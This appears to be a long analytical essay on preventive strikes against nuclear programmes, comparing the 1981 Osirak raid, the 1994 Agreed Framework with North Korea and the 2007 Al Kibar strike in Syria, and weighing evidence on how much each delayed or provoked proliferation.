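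Israel had grounds for suspicion because in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, had publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Ford (2005), in the US Air Force study *Israel’s Attack on Osiraq*, counts seven years of Israeli diplomacy and covert action before the raid. Israel pressed France and the United States to stop the project, and in April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor's core in France as it awaited shipment. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq war, but hit only secondary buildings. By then the American ambassador to Israel had warned Washington that an Israeli attack was likely. Shoval describes Israeli documents that include the government's 1980 decision to plan one.

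Israel timed the raid more by the reactor's start-up than by any estimate of when Iraq would have a bomb. It argued that bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material as far as Baghdad. *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations* (1983), a report by a UN panel of experts that was otherwise severely critical of Israel, called Israel's estimate of the consequences unlikely but not unrealistic. Israel therefore had to strike before start-up or accept a strike with much worse consequences later, although Iraq would still have been a long way from having enough plutonium for a bomb. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election three weeks after the raid, which his party won.

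Eight F-16s bombed the reactor while six F-15s escorted them. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died. Begin said afterwards, "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" (*Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine. According to Country Studies, his government also claimed that Iraq was producing nuclear bombs at the plant, which was false because the reactor had never run.

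The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The United States also suspended deliveries of F-16s to Israel, but resumed them within months. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, which draws on newly declassified files, explains part of this leniency. The raid surprised the Reagan administration, which softened its response after discovering that the Carter administration had known a strike was likely.

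The bombs wrecked the reactor but not the fuel, most of which was in the smaller reactor's pool. The UN panel expected reconstruction to take at least five years, while the CIA, in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), thought the French could do it in one to three, but the reactor was never rebuilt. A British telegram of December 1981, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), reported that talks on a replacement were slow because the Iraqis seemed unsure what site and fuel they wanted. France was insisting on fuel of much lower enrichment, and the war with Iran was draining Iraq's money.

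### Iraq's programme before and after

Before the raid Iraq had foreign equipment, some trained scientists and a leader who wanted a bomb, but little organisation for building one. Reiter puts the nuclear programme at 400 scientists and $400 million. Its leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Braut-Hegghammer, whose *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) drew on several new Iraqi sources, described Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, 2025).

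In September 1981 Saddam brought Jafar back to work. Saddam told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and that the goal was now to build a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could go on confirming that Osirak was a ruin while the weapons work took place elsewhere. The scientists turned to enriching uranium and tried several methods at once, chiefly electromagnetic separation and, later, gas centrifuges built with West German technology. In 1985 they also started Project 182, which aimed to build a secret reactor for making plutonium, but it never got beyond theoretical studies.

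Reiter puts the later programme at 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come from Jafar's memoir and from Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi physicist, whose former co-author came to think he exaggerated his experiences. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, gives 5,000 people, which would still be a twelvefold increase. Neither figure isolates the effect of the raid, because the comparison covers most of a decade and the programme might have grown somewhat without it.

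Other governments did not see it happening. In June 1983, nearly two years after Jafar returned to work, the CIA reported that it still could not identify a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It judged that without much more foreign help Iraq could not produce the material for a bomb before the 1990s, and that even then it would depend on a foreign supplier for a large reactor. The agency had noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but its analysts still focused mainly on plutonium.

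After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its scientists began a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. They had the 12 kg of French fuel that had survived the raid, and about 14 kg of uranium enriched to 80 percent, which they planned to enrich further in some 50 centrifuges. The two stocks together contained about 22 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than a significant quantity. Some UN inspectors later speculated that Iraq could have assembled a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts this, because the scientists had not yet built the centrifuges and still had several bomb design problems to solve.

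The American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, and UN inspectors then found and dismantled the secret programme, a large-scale case of sneak-out. Thome (1992), who served on the IAEA team sent to Iraq after the war, writes that the agency had known only what it learned from two inspections a year at Tuwaitha, the declared research centre where Osirak had stood.

### Could Osirak have supplied a bomb?

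Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Ford estimates a delay of at least five to ten years. Both estimates can be right only if Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb sooner, and Reiter argues that Osirak would not have given it one.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made vary greatly. The table lists the main ones, most of them collected by Reiter, with the time each implies the reactor would have needed to make one significant quantity.

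| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, natural uranium in empty core positions | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| IAEA, and Iraq's own estimate of 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket of uranium around the core | up to 10 kg | 10 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

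Much of the spread in estimates of Osirak's potential plutonium output comes from different assumptions about how openly Iraq would have misused the reactor. Iraq could have made far more plutonium by surrounding the core with uranium than by filling the empty positions inside it, but the CIA thought Iraq could hardly surround the core without the IAEA or the French noticing.

The less conspicuous method would also have been hard to hide. The IAEA analyzed it in a December 1981 paper, which the UN study reprints. To produce enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to insert and remove about 500 natural uranium assemblies, each weighing up to 20 kg and intensely radioactive on removal. That is about 1,000 movements through a transparent pool. The process would also have burned fuel so fast that the operators would have needed about 100 replacement fuel assemblies, adding another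 200 movements. They would have had to restore the core to its normal arrangement before every inspection, and France, which supplied the fuel, would have seen the extra demand.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, did not believe the inspections would have worked. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, he pointed out that inspectors had to give notice and had limited authority, and that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. Iraq had also kept inspectors away for some months after the Iranian raid of 1980, saying the site was unsafe. Reiter replies that French technicians stayed on the site during that time and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. He adds that the agreement with France provided for technicians at the reactor until 1989, and that they filed daily reports.

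The IAEA had drafted a plan for cameras in the reactor hall, but it had not taken effect when Israel bombed the reactor, and France's right to be present at the site would have lapsed before the Gulf War. The argument that safeguards would have protected against covert cheating is therefore strong for the early and middle 1980s and weaker after that.

It also assumes that France would have cut off the fuel. Reiter notes that France declined to rebuild the reactor even though Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for a new one. He takes this as a sign that France put nonproliferation ahead of money. That evidence is ambiguous, because the war with Iran also kept European engineers away.

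Plutonium alone would not have given Iraq a bomb. By 1991 Iraq had still not solved several weapon-design problems that would have delayed a plutonium bomb as well as a uranium one. Hamza claimed that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid. Reiter points out that this would have required a few hundred people to finish by then work that thousands of people with a far larger budget never finished.

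### Did the raid provoke the programme?

A provocation effect occurs when a measure meant to delay a state's nuclear program increases the state's resolve or effort. In August 1981, weeks after the raid, the US State Department's intelligence branch concluded that it had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased Iraq's interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

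Braut-Hegghammer finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years after the attack. She concludes that a preventive attack can increase the long-term risk of proliferation even when it destroys its target.

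Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam needed no provoking. The best evidence is in Iraqi state records that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) uses them to argue that he wanted a bomb mainly for offensive purposes. *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011), which quotes the records at length, remarks that Saddam made a better case for an Israeli strike than Israel's own officials could have. In a June 1978 speech, he said that Israel would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Arab armies advanced, and that the Arabs would have to stop unless they had such weapons too. In March 1979, he told senior officials that a bomb would let Iraq fight a long conventional war to retake the land lost in 1967.

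These records show that Saddam already wanted a bomb before the raid, but they are weaker evidence that he had a programme to build one. At the 1979 meeting he proposed pressing the Soviet Union for a weapon ("we only want one weapon"), which would be surprising if he thought his own scientists were about to supply it. Hamza says that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but Hamza is the least reliable of the witnesses.

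The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis points out in *Osirak Revisited* (2005) that most of the others date the start of the weapons effort to just after the raid. They published their accounts long afterwards and had some reason to present their earlier work as innocent, but the sequence of events supports them. By June 1981, Iraq had been at war with Iran for nine months and Iran had already bombed the same site, yet Jafar was still in custody. Saddam put him back to work three months after the Israeli raid. This timing is hard to explain unless the raid played some part, even if it changed Saddam's priorities more than his aims.

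### What each side has to assume

The raid caused a long delay only if Iraq would otherwise have had a plutonium bomb by about 1990. Saddam would have had to order the diversion of nuclear material, the French and the IAEA would have had to miss it or let it pass, and a small team would have had to design a working weapon. Tamsett suggests an easier path, in which Iraq spends its enrichment money on secret plutonium reactors instead. Reiter doubts that this would have been faster, because he thinks Iraq would first have taken some years to give up on Osirak. Project 182 also relied on pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from the bombed reactor.

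The claim that the raid accelerated Iraq's programme assumes instead that the programme would have stayed small if Israel had left it alone, which is also doubtful. Saddam built up a huge chemical arsenal during the war with Iran, and he might well have spent more on nuclear weapons for the same reasons. Reiter's narrower claim, that the raid caused little delay, does not depend on this assumption. It is better supported because it rests on the reactor's limits and on design problems that Iraq demonstrably still had in 1991.

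Iraqi budgets and orders from before June 1981 would be the best evidence for settling the dispute. If they showed a plan to divert plutonium or a weapons team with its own funds, they would support the strike's defenders. Minutes from the summer of 1981 that gave Saddam's reasons for recalling Jafar would help test the claim that the strike provoked Iraq to seek nuclear weapons. French files might show how France planned to respond if Iraq cheated. The American documents released so far cannot replace these records because they include hardly any intelligence assessments of Iraq's nuclear intentions from 1980 and 1981.

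The raid is regarded as a success in large part because Iraq later invaded Kuwait. Jafar estimated in 1990 that by 1993 or 1994 the centrifuges would be ready and Iraq would have enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, thought it could have had enough for two by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997. Fields, writing after the 2025 strikes on Iran, also estimates that without the war Iraq would have had a nuclear capability by the mid-to-late 1990s. If Saddam had invaded five years later, the raid would probably now be commonly cited as a failure.

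Nobody in 1981 could have planned for Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. According to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), Saddam decided to invade because he feared that the United States and Israel, unchecked after the Cold War, would try to destabilise his regime, and he came to see Kuwait's overproduction of oil as part of their plot.

Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, argues that the raid delayed Iraq's programme just long enough to keep Saddam from ever getting a bomb. His argument has some merit, because a delay is valuable partly because it gives time for an unexpected event to interrupt the programme, and Saddam was unusually likely to cause one. He had invaded Iran less than a year before the raid, so it was reasonable to expect another reckless war. But the invasion of Kuwait would also have interrupted a programme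 that Israel had never bombed. Pollack's argument works only if that programme would have produced a bomb before 1991, and the evidence for that is thin.

Lewis says he would rather have a plutonium reactor under safeguards than a secret enrichment programme. Israel's leaders did not think they faced that choice, because they expected the safeguards to fail and do not seem to have expected the enrichment programme. Later governments considering a strike knew from Iraq's example that a secret programme might follow. Reiter notes that Iraq, North Korea and Iran all dispersed and concealed their nuclear facilities after 1981. Ford, who rates the raid much more highly, expected the next strike to buy less time for the same reason.

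## The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea

In June 1994 the United States came close to bombing a North Korean reactor, as Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed on 21 October 1994, North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years. The agreement collapsed in the winter of 2002–03, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Former officials still disagree about whether the agreement achieved a useful eight-year delay or rewarded North Korea for switching to uranium enrichment.

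### The crisis and the plan to strike

The reactor stood at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. Engineers call it the 5-megawatt reactor after its electrical output, which is tiny for a power station. It was a more direct source of bomb material than Osirak because it ran on natural uranium and so made plutonium in its ordinary fuel. North Korea had also built it without a foreign supplier that could cut off that fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), it started up in 1986 and could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year. A nearby plant could separate the plutonium.

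In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal while it talked to the United States. In the spring of 1994 it began to unload fuel from its reactor. The 8,000 or so fuel rods probably contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, which the Carnegie Endowment (2003) estimated was enough for five or six bombs.

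William Perry, the US secretary of defence, had the Pentagon plan an attack with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017). Ashton Carter, who worked on the plan as an assistant secretary, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that the planners were confident they could destroy even a running reactor without releasing a radioactive plume. Israel had struck Osirak before it started up to avoid such a plume. The planners expected the attack to bury the plutonium and set North Korea back many years.

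They also thought North Korea might respond by shelling Seoul and sending its army south. Ashton Carter writes that the United States and its allies would win such a war, but that it could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. The Pentagon estimated 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months, according to Newser's *Pentagon in 1994*. That April, South Korea's defence minister told Perry that "the country will be totally wiped out" in another war, according to records published by the National Security Archive. Israel had faced no comparable risk in 1981, when Iraq was already fighting Iran. Perry decided not to go ahead.

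Nobody can say how long the strike would have delayed the programme. It would have missed any plutonium North Korea had already separated, and it might have led the country to continue the programme in secret, as Iraq did.

Former president Jimmy Carter, who had a standing invitation to Pyongyang, helped resolve the crisis. Clinton and his advisers let him go with mixed feelings, according to PBS's *20 years later, commemorating war averted*. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, told Carter that the remaining inspectors could stay and that he would freeze the programme if the United States resumed high-level talks. Clinton agreed and suspended his push for sanctions. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* complained that Clinton had briefly lost control of his own foreign policy. A more favourable account published by the Arms Control Association argues that North Korea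 needed both the prospect of growing isolation and a face-saving exit, which Clinton had kept pressing his advisers to provide.

### The bargain

North Korea agreed to shut down the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant, and to stop building two much larger reactors, a 50-megawatt one at Yongbyon and a 200-megawatt one at Taechon. The spent fuel rods would stay in sealed canisters under IAEA monitoring until they could be shipped out of the country. In return, an international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two light-water power reactors, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

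The Agreed Framework left the hardest steps until last. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until much of the work on the new reactors was done, and it did not have to finish dismantling its plants until both reactors were complete. This order protected North Korea if the United States failed to meet its commitments, but it also left the country with everything it needed to start again.

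The agreement achieved very little when judged by breakout time. *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* (Albright and Higgins, 2000) puts the reprocessing plant's capacity at 60 to 70 kg of plutonium a year. At that rate, North Korea could have separated a significant quantity from the stored rods in six or seven weeks, and all their plutonium in four to six months, at any point during the eight-year freeze. The value of the freeze lay in the plutonium that North Korea did not make or separate in those years, which a breakout estimate does not measure.

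### The plutonium North Korea did not make

Estimates of that plutonium depend mostly on the two large, unfinished reactors. Albright and Higgins thought that without the agreement all three reactors would have been running by about 2000 and making 210 to 280 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 40 to 55 bombs at 5 kg each. (At the IAEA's more cautious figure of 8 kg, it would be enough for 26 to 35.) The table applies their figures to the period up to the end of 2002, assuming the two large reactors had run for two years by then.

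| Source | Plutonium by end of 2002 | Bombs at 5 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| Rods unloaded in 1994 | 25–30 kg | 5–6 |
| 5-megawatt reactor, eight more years | up to 48 kg | up to 9 |
| Two larger reactors, two years | about 410–550 kg | about 80–110 |

Only the first two rows count plants that existed in 1994, and together they come to about 15 bombs. The third row explains the much larger numbers that defenders of the agreement often give. According to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, thought North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003 without the agreement. Ashton Carter put the figure at about 50.

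The large reactors may well not have been ready. Sokolski (2002), in *Beyond the Agreed Framework*, a critical analysis written as the deal was collapsing, reports that IAEA staff who visited the 50-megawatt reactor in 1994 found essential parts missing. The 200-megawatt reactor did not yet have complete outer walls. North Korea's economic collapse and famine in the mid-1990s might well have delayed construction further. By 2002 the freeze had probably prevented the production of at least 15 bombs' worth of plutonium, but 100 looks like an upper limit.

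North Korea never resumed work on either of the large reactors, even after it abandoned the agreement. The temporary freeze thus became permanent for the part of the programme that could have produced the most plutonium.

Some members of Congress objected that the light-water reactors would make even more plutonium than the reactors they replaced. A House committee claimed that they could supply 65 bombs a year, more than five times as many as North Korea's own reactors. Albright and Higgins replied that the comparison left out the reactor at Taechon. With Taechon included, the light-water reactors could supply 60 to 65 bombs a year and North Korea's own reactors 40 to 55. North Korea also had no plant suited to reprocessing light-water fuel and would have struggled to build a large one unnoticed. The consortium could also demand the spent fuel back.

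### What the allies did with the eight years

The United States treated the freeze as if it had solved the problem. Ashton Carter writes that after the crisis eased, the country turned its attention to the Balkans and elsewhere and had no strategy for North Korea beyond the agreement. Congress was reluctant to pay for the fuel oil, which often arrived late. The reactors fell much further behind. By 2000, Albright and Higgins expected the first to start operating in 2007. *Agreed Framework*, an encyclopedia article, dates the start of its construction to August 2002, when both reactors should have been nearly finished.

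North Korea regained Washington's attention in August 1998 by firing a missile over Japan. Many American and Japanese politicians wanted to drop the agreement. Clinton asked Perry, who had left the government, to review the policy, with Ashton Carter as his adviser. They decided against trying to undermine the regime, partly because the weapons were a near-term problem and a collapse was at best a distant prospect. In May 1999 they went to Pyongyang and offered a choice. If North Korea verifiably gave up its nuclear and missile programmes, the United States would declare that it had no hostile intent and its allies would expand trade and contacts. If not, the United States and its allies would use every means of pressure, including some that risked war.

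Some progress followed. Perry and Ashton Carter recall in *The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times, that North Korea suspended its long-range missile tests and let Americans inspect a mountain where they suspected secret nuclear work. In October 2000 US secretary of state Madeleine Albright met Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father, to discuss ending the missile programme. The National Security Archive calls her visit the high point of relations between the two countries. Clinton left office three months later without a missile deal.

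President George W. Bush began a new policy review. Some officials in his administration thought the agreement had averted a disaster, while others objected that it left the plutonium programme intact. Ashton Carter thinks both groups were right. In January 2002 Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". Perry and Carter had advised against making regime change the aim, because a promise not to seek it was one of the few things the United States could offer without giving up much.

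### Secret enrichment and the collapse

Inspectors could fully verify the freeze at Yongbyon, but the agreement gave them no regular access to the rest of the country. North Korea used this gap to pursue uranium enrichment in secret, a case of sneak-out. In a November 2002 estimate that Sokolski reprints, the CIA judged that the effort had begun about two years earlier and that North Korea had started seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001. The CIA also reported that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, US officials argued that the enrichment effort broke the letter and the spirit of the agreement because both governments had promised to work for a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons.

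American diplomats raised the matter in Pyongyang in October 2002 and said that the North Koreans had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium suspended the fuel oil in November. In December, PBS reports, North Korea turned off the monitoring equipment and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the reactor soon after. In April it claimed to have nearly finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods, according to the Congressional Research Service.

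North Korea expelled the inspectors openly and everyone knew where the rods were, so detection was almost immediate. The United States still had some months to act before most of the plutonium was extracted, which is the warning time that a delay is supposed to provide. But it was preparing to invade Iraq and did not use that time. Ashton Carter complains that it did nothing while North Korea may already have been trucking the rods to places that neither inspectors nor bombs could reach.

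North Korea did not test a device until 9 October 2006, more than three years later. The yield was less than a kiloton, so its engineers had probably not yet mastered the design. Time to a weapon was much longer than breakout time in this case, although North Korea may have had an untested bomb earlier.

### Was it a mistake to end the freeze?

The best-known defence of the agreement comes from Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010. In *Hinge Points*, written with Serbin, he argues that North Korea followed a "dual-track strategy" of diplomacy and nuclear development, with each as insurance in case the other failed. Agreements slowed the nuclear track when diplomacy looked promising. On this view, secret enrichment was a hedge and did not prove that North Korea had never meant to deal. Hecker blames a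 series of decisions in Washington for the arsenal that followed, though he also thinks North Korea sometimes sped up the nuclear track too soon.

He considers the October 2002 decision perhaps the most fateful of these. The Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point* argues that North Korea then had no nuclear weapons and at most a few kilograms of plutonium, and that the Bush administration should have fixed the agreement's defects instead of ending it.

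US intelligence agencies, however, had judged since the early 1990s that North Korea had one or possibly two weapons, made from plutonium it separated before the freeze. Japanese estimates of that plutonium went as high as 24 kg, and South Korean estimates as high as 22 kg. If the agencies were right, the freeze limited the size of North Korea's arsenal but did not delay its first bomb. The weak test of 2006 fits Hecker's view better, but it does not rule out that North Korea had a crude device in 2002.

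Sokolski doubted that the size of the arsenal mattered much. He calculated that enrichment could give North Korea as many as 30 bombs by 2009 even if the freeze held, for a total of 10 to 40. Ending the freeze would add 45 to 60. He thought having 100 or more weapons rather than 20 to 40 would make little military or political difference, and that the United States needed to do more than prolong the agreement. Ashton Carter disagreed. He argued that a state with only a few bombs would probably keep them, but one with a surplus might sell some, and that more material would be loose if the regime fell.

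Sokolski's forecast for the enrichment programme proved far too high. In 2010, *North Korea's Choice* (Hecker, Lee and Braun) still described North Korea as having "no nuclear arsenal to speak of". The CIA had become less specific soon after its 2002 warning. According to the Arms Control Association's *Deconstructed*, the CIA's next report described only a "goal" of building a centrifuge plant, and the one after that did not mention the programme. This led some critics of the Bush administration to question the accusation itself. *Did North Korea Cheat?* argued that Washington should deal first with the plutonium North Korea had reprocessed since the framework broke down, because it was a more immediate threat than any enrichment.

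In November 2010, North Korea ended doubts about whether it was enriching uranium by showing Hecker's team a modern centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. Hecker and Serbin's slides, *North Korea Hinge Points* (2021), estimate that at the end of 2020 it had 25 to 48 kg of plutonium and, with high uncertainty, 650 to 900 kg of highly enriched uranium. If that uranium was weapons-grade, it amounted to 23 to 32 significant quantities, compared with three to six of plutonium. The critics were therefore right that enrichment could replace the plutonium production the freeze had stopped, but wrong about how soon it would matter.

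The decision of 2002 still looks like a poor one, because the United States responded to a centrifuge plant that was years from operating by ending the arrangement that kept five or six bombs' worth of plutonium in sealed canisters. A repaired agreement would have had to cover enrichment and allow inspections outside Yongbyon. North Korea might have refused, but the Bush administration could have found out while the fuel rods were still under seal. It is much less certain that any terms would have held for long, since neither government could guarantee that it would keep to them in the future. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem.

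### The arsenal since

Hecker estimates that North Korea's arsenal grew slowly at first, from no bombs in 2000 to enough material for four to six in 2008, and then to about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. In September 2017 North Korea tested a device with a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons, probably a hydrogen bomb, and two months later it launched a missile that could reach all of the United States. Inspectors had returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a later agreement, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009, and the IAEA now relies on satellite images and published information. In November 2026 the agency said that the exterior of another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant had been complete since October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

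Estimates of North Korea's present arsenal vary widely. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the country had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. By Albright and Higgins's figures, the three frozen reactors could have made the plutonium for 60 bombs in a year and a half or less. In August 2026 President Trump put the number of warheads at 57. South Korea's defence minister replied that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, then explained that he was quoting a private institute, as Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports. Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, describes a think tank's even higher estimate and its projection that the arsenal could reach 400 by 2040.

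## The 2007 Israeli strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor

While the Agreed Framework kept North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon shut, North Koreans were secretly helping Syria build a close copy of it. On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, at Al Kibar in the country's eastern desert, shortly before it could have started up. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has found evidence that it tried to build another reactor. Al Kibar is probably the best example of a strike that ended a nuclear programme, although the strike may not have been the only reason it ended.

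### The reactor and how the United States found it

In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (April 2008), US officials said they thought that nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea had begun around 1997 and construction of the reactor in 2001. Like North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, Al Kibar used graphite and natural uranium, so Syria needed no enrichment plant to fuel it. Only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. Al Kibar had no power lines to carry electricity away, and the officials thought it was poorly suited to research.

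The IAEA later estimated Al Kibar's thermal power at 25 megawatts or more, about the same as Yongbyon's. If it had matched Yongbyon's output of about 6 kg of plutonium a year, it would have made a significant quantity in about 16 months of operation. Syria's only declared reactor was a very small research reactor, so Al Kibar was a pure case of sneak-out.

The builders chose a canyon near the Euphrates and put much of the reactor below ground. They added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise its outline, which resembled that of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, and stored cooling water in an underground tank. By 2003 American analysts judged that contacts between North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrians were probably about a nuclear project, but they did not know where it was. Reports in 2005 pointed to Deir ez-Zor province. Analysts then searched satellite images and found a large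 building whose purpose they could not determine from the images.

In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and around the building during construction. Analysts matched the doors, windows and ducts to those in the satellite images. One photograph showed vertical tubes for fuel and control rods in much the same arrangement as at Yongbyon. The officials would not say where the photographs came from. Detection had taken about six years, which left only a few months to choose and carry out a response.

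### Diplomacy or force

US intelligence agencies told President George W. Bush that the building was a reactor and that its purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. They had high confidence in the first judgement but low confidence in the second, because they had little direct evidence of a weapons programme. They had found neither a reprocessing plant nor a team designing a bomb, and were inferring a programme from the lack of any other plausible use for the reactor. Intelligence officials insisted in 2008 that they had nonetheless believed both judgements.

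This was an awkward basis for a war four years after the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons it never found. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted an American air strike. Bush preferred diplomacy backed by a threat of force, to get Syria to dismantle the reactor or permanently disable it before it started running. Diplomacy would have let inspectors examine the site intact, and a Syrian refusal would have given the United States a stronger case for bombing.

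But confronting Syria would have revealed that its reactor had been discovered. Syria could then have stalled while it loaded the fuel, after which an attack might have spread radioactive material, the same problem that had hurried Israel in 1981. The outside work was complete by early August 2007. From then on, the officials said, they had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time, although it would likely need weeks or months of testing first.

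Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence and decided not to wait. According to the 2008 briefing, Israel neither sought nor received American approval, and the United States shared intelligence but did not help with targeting. The raid brought down the central reactor hall before Syria had loaded any fuel. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "damaged beyond repair".

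Syria's later behaviour suggests that diplomacy would have been slow at best. It allowed the IAEA to visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused for years to discuss it seriously. This evidence is imperfect because Syria had nothing to gain by admitting to a reactor it had already lost, whereas an admission before the raid might have spared it an attack.

### The silence

The Israeli government did not claim responsibility for the 2007 strike, whereas Menachem Begin had announced the 1981 Osirak raid and based a doctrine on it. The United States said nothing officially for seven months, and President Bashar al-Assad maintained that the target was an unused military building. Newspapers reported by mid-October that it was a reactor, but no government involved confirmed this at the time.

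The silence was deliberate, because the American officials believed Assad would have felt great pressure to retaliate if the facts had become public and official, which might have started a regional war. The Washington Times (2008) summarised their aim as giving Damascus breathing room.

Behind this policy is a more general argument that keeping a strike secret makes it less provocative. A leader whose country has been bombed is under pressure to respond partly because his army, public and allies may think him weak if he does nothing, and other enemies may be encouraged. If the attacker does not boast and the leader can deny that anything important was hit, he can absorb the loss without appearing to back down. Assad's cover story may also have made rebuilding harder, because he could not openly call for replacing a reactor that he said had never existed.

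The argument explains Syria's restraint better than it explains why Syria did not build another reactor. Silence can remove public pressure to retaliate, but Assad still knew what he had lost and who had destroyed it. Saddam Hussein did not retaliate for the widely publicised Osirak raid, but he responded with a secret weapons programme. A leader could make that choice without any public pressure.

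Syria was also much weaker than Israel and might have held back anyway. When the United States released its photographs in April 2008, Associated Press (2008) reported that Assad scoffed at the claim and asked why anyone would leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. He again did not retaliate. This is consistent with the officials' judgement that the danger had passed by then, but also with Syria never having intended to fight. By the time Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018, Syria was seven years into a civil war.

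Silence about the strike gave Syria time to destroy evidence. Syria removed equipment from the ruins at night or under tarpaulins, blew up what remained of the building on 10 October 2007, and had buried the debris by the end of that month. The IAEA did not receive the American information until 2008. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA regretted both that delay and the use of force before it could establish the facts.

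### What inspectors found

That report concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Syria had said it was a missile facility, and that the pumps on the river supplied a water treatment plant about 5 km away. The IAEA found that the pumps had fed the building before the raid, and that Syria connected them to the treatment plant only afterwards. Its inspectors had also collected uranium particles at the site. Syria said these came from Israeli munitions, but the agency thought that improbable. In the same year, the IAEA's board found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement.

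The investigation then made little progress until the last year of Assad's rule, when inspectors took samples at three related sites. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that samples from one site contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into oxide. Assad fell in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new government promised the IAEA unrestricted access.

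In July 2026 Syria told the IAEA about another site, where the old government had hidden uranium. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) reports that 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods, roughly one full load for a reactor of Yongbyon's size. It also reports that the fuel for the Al Kibar reactor was made in Syria.

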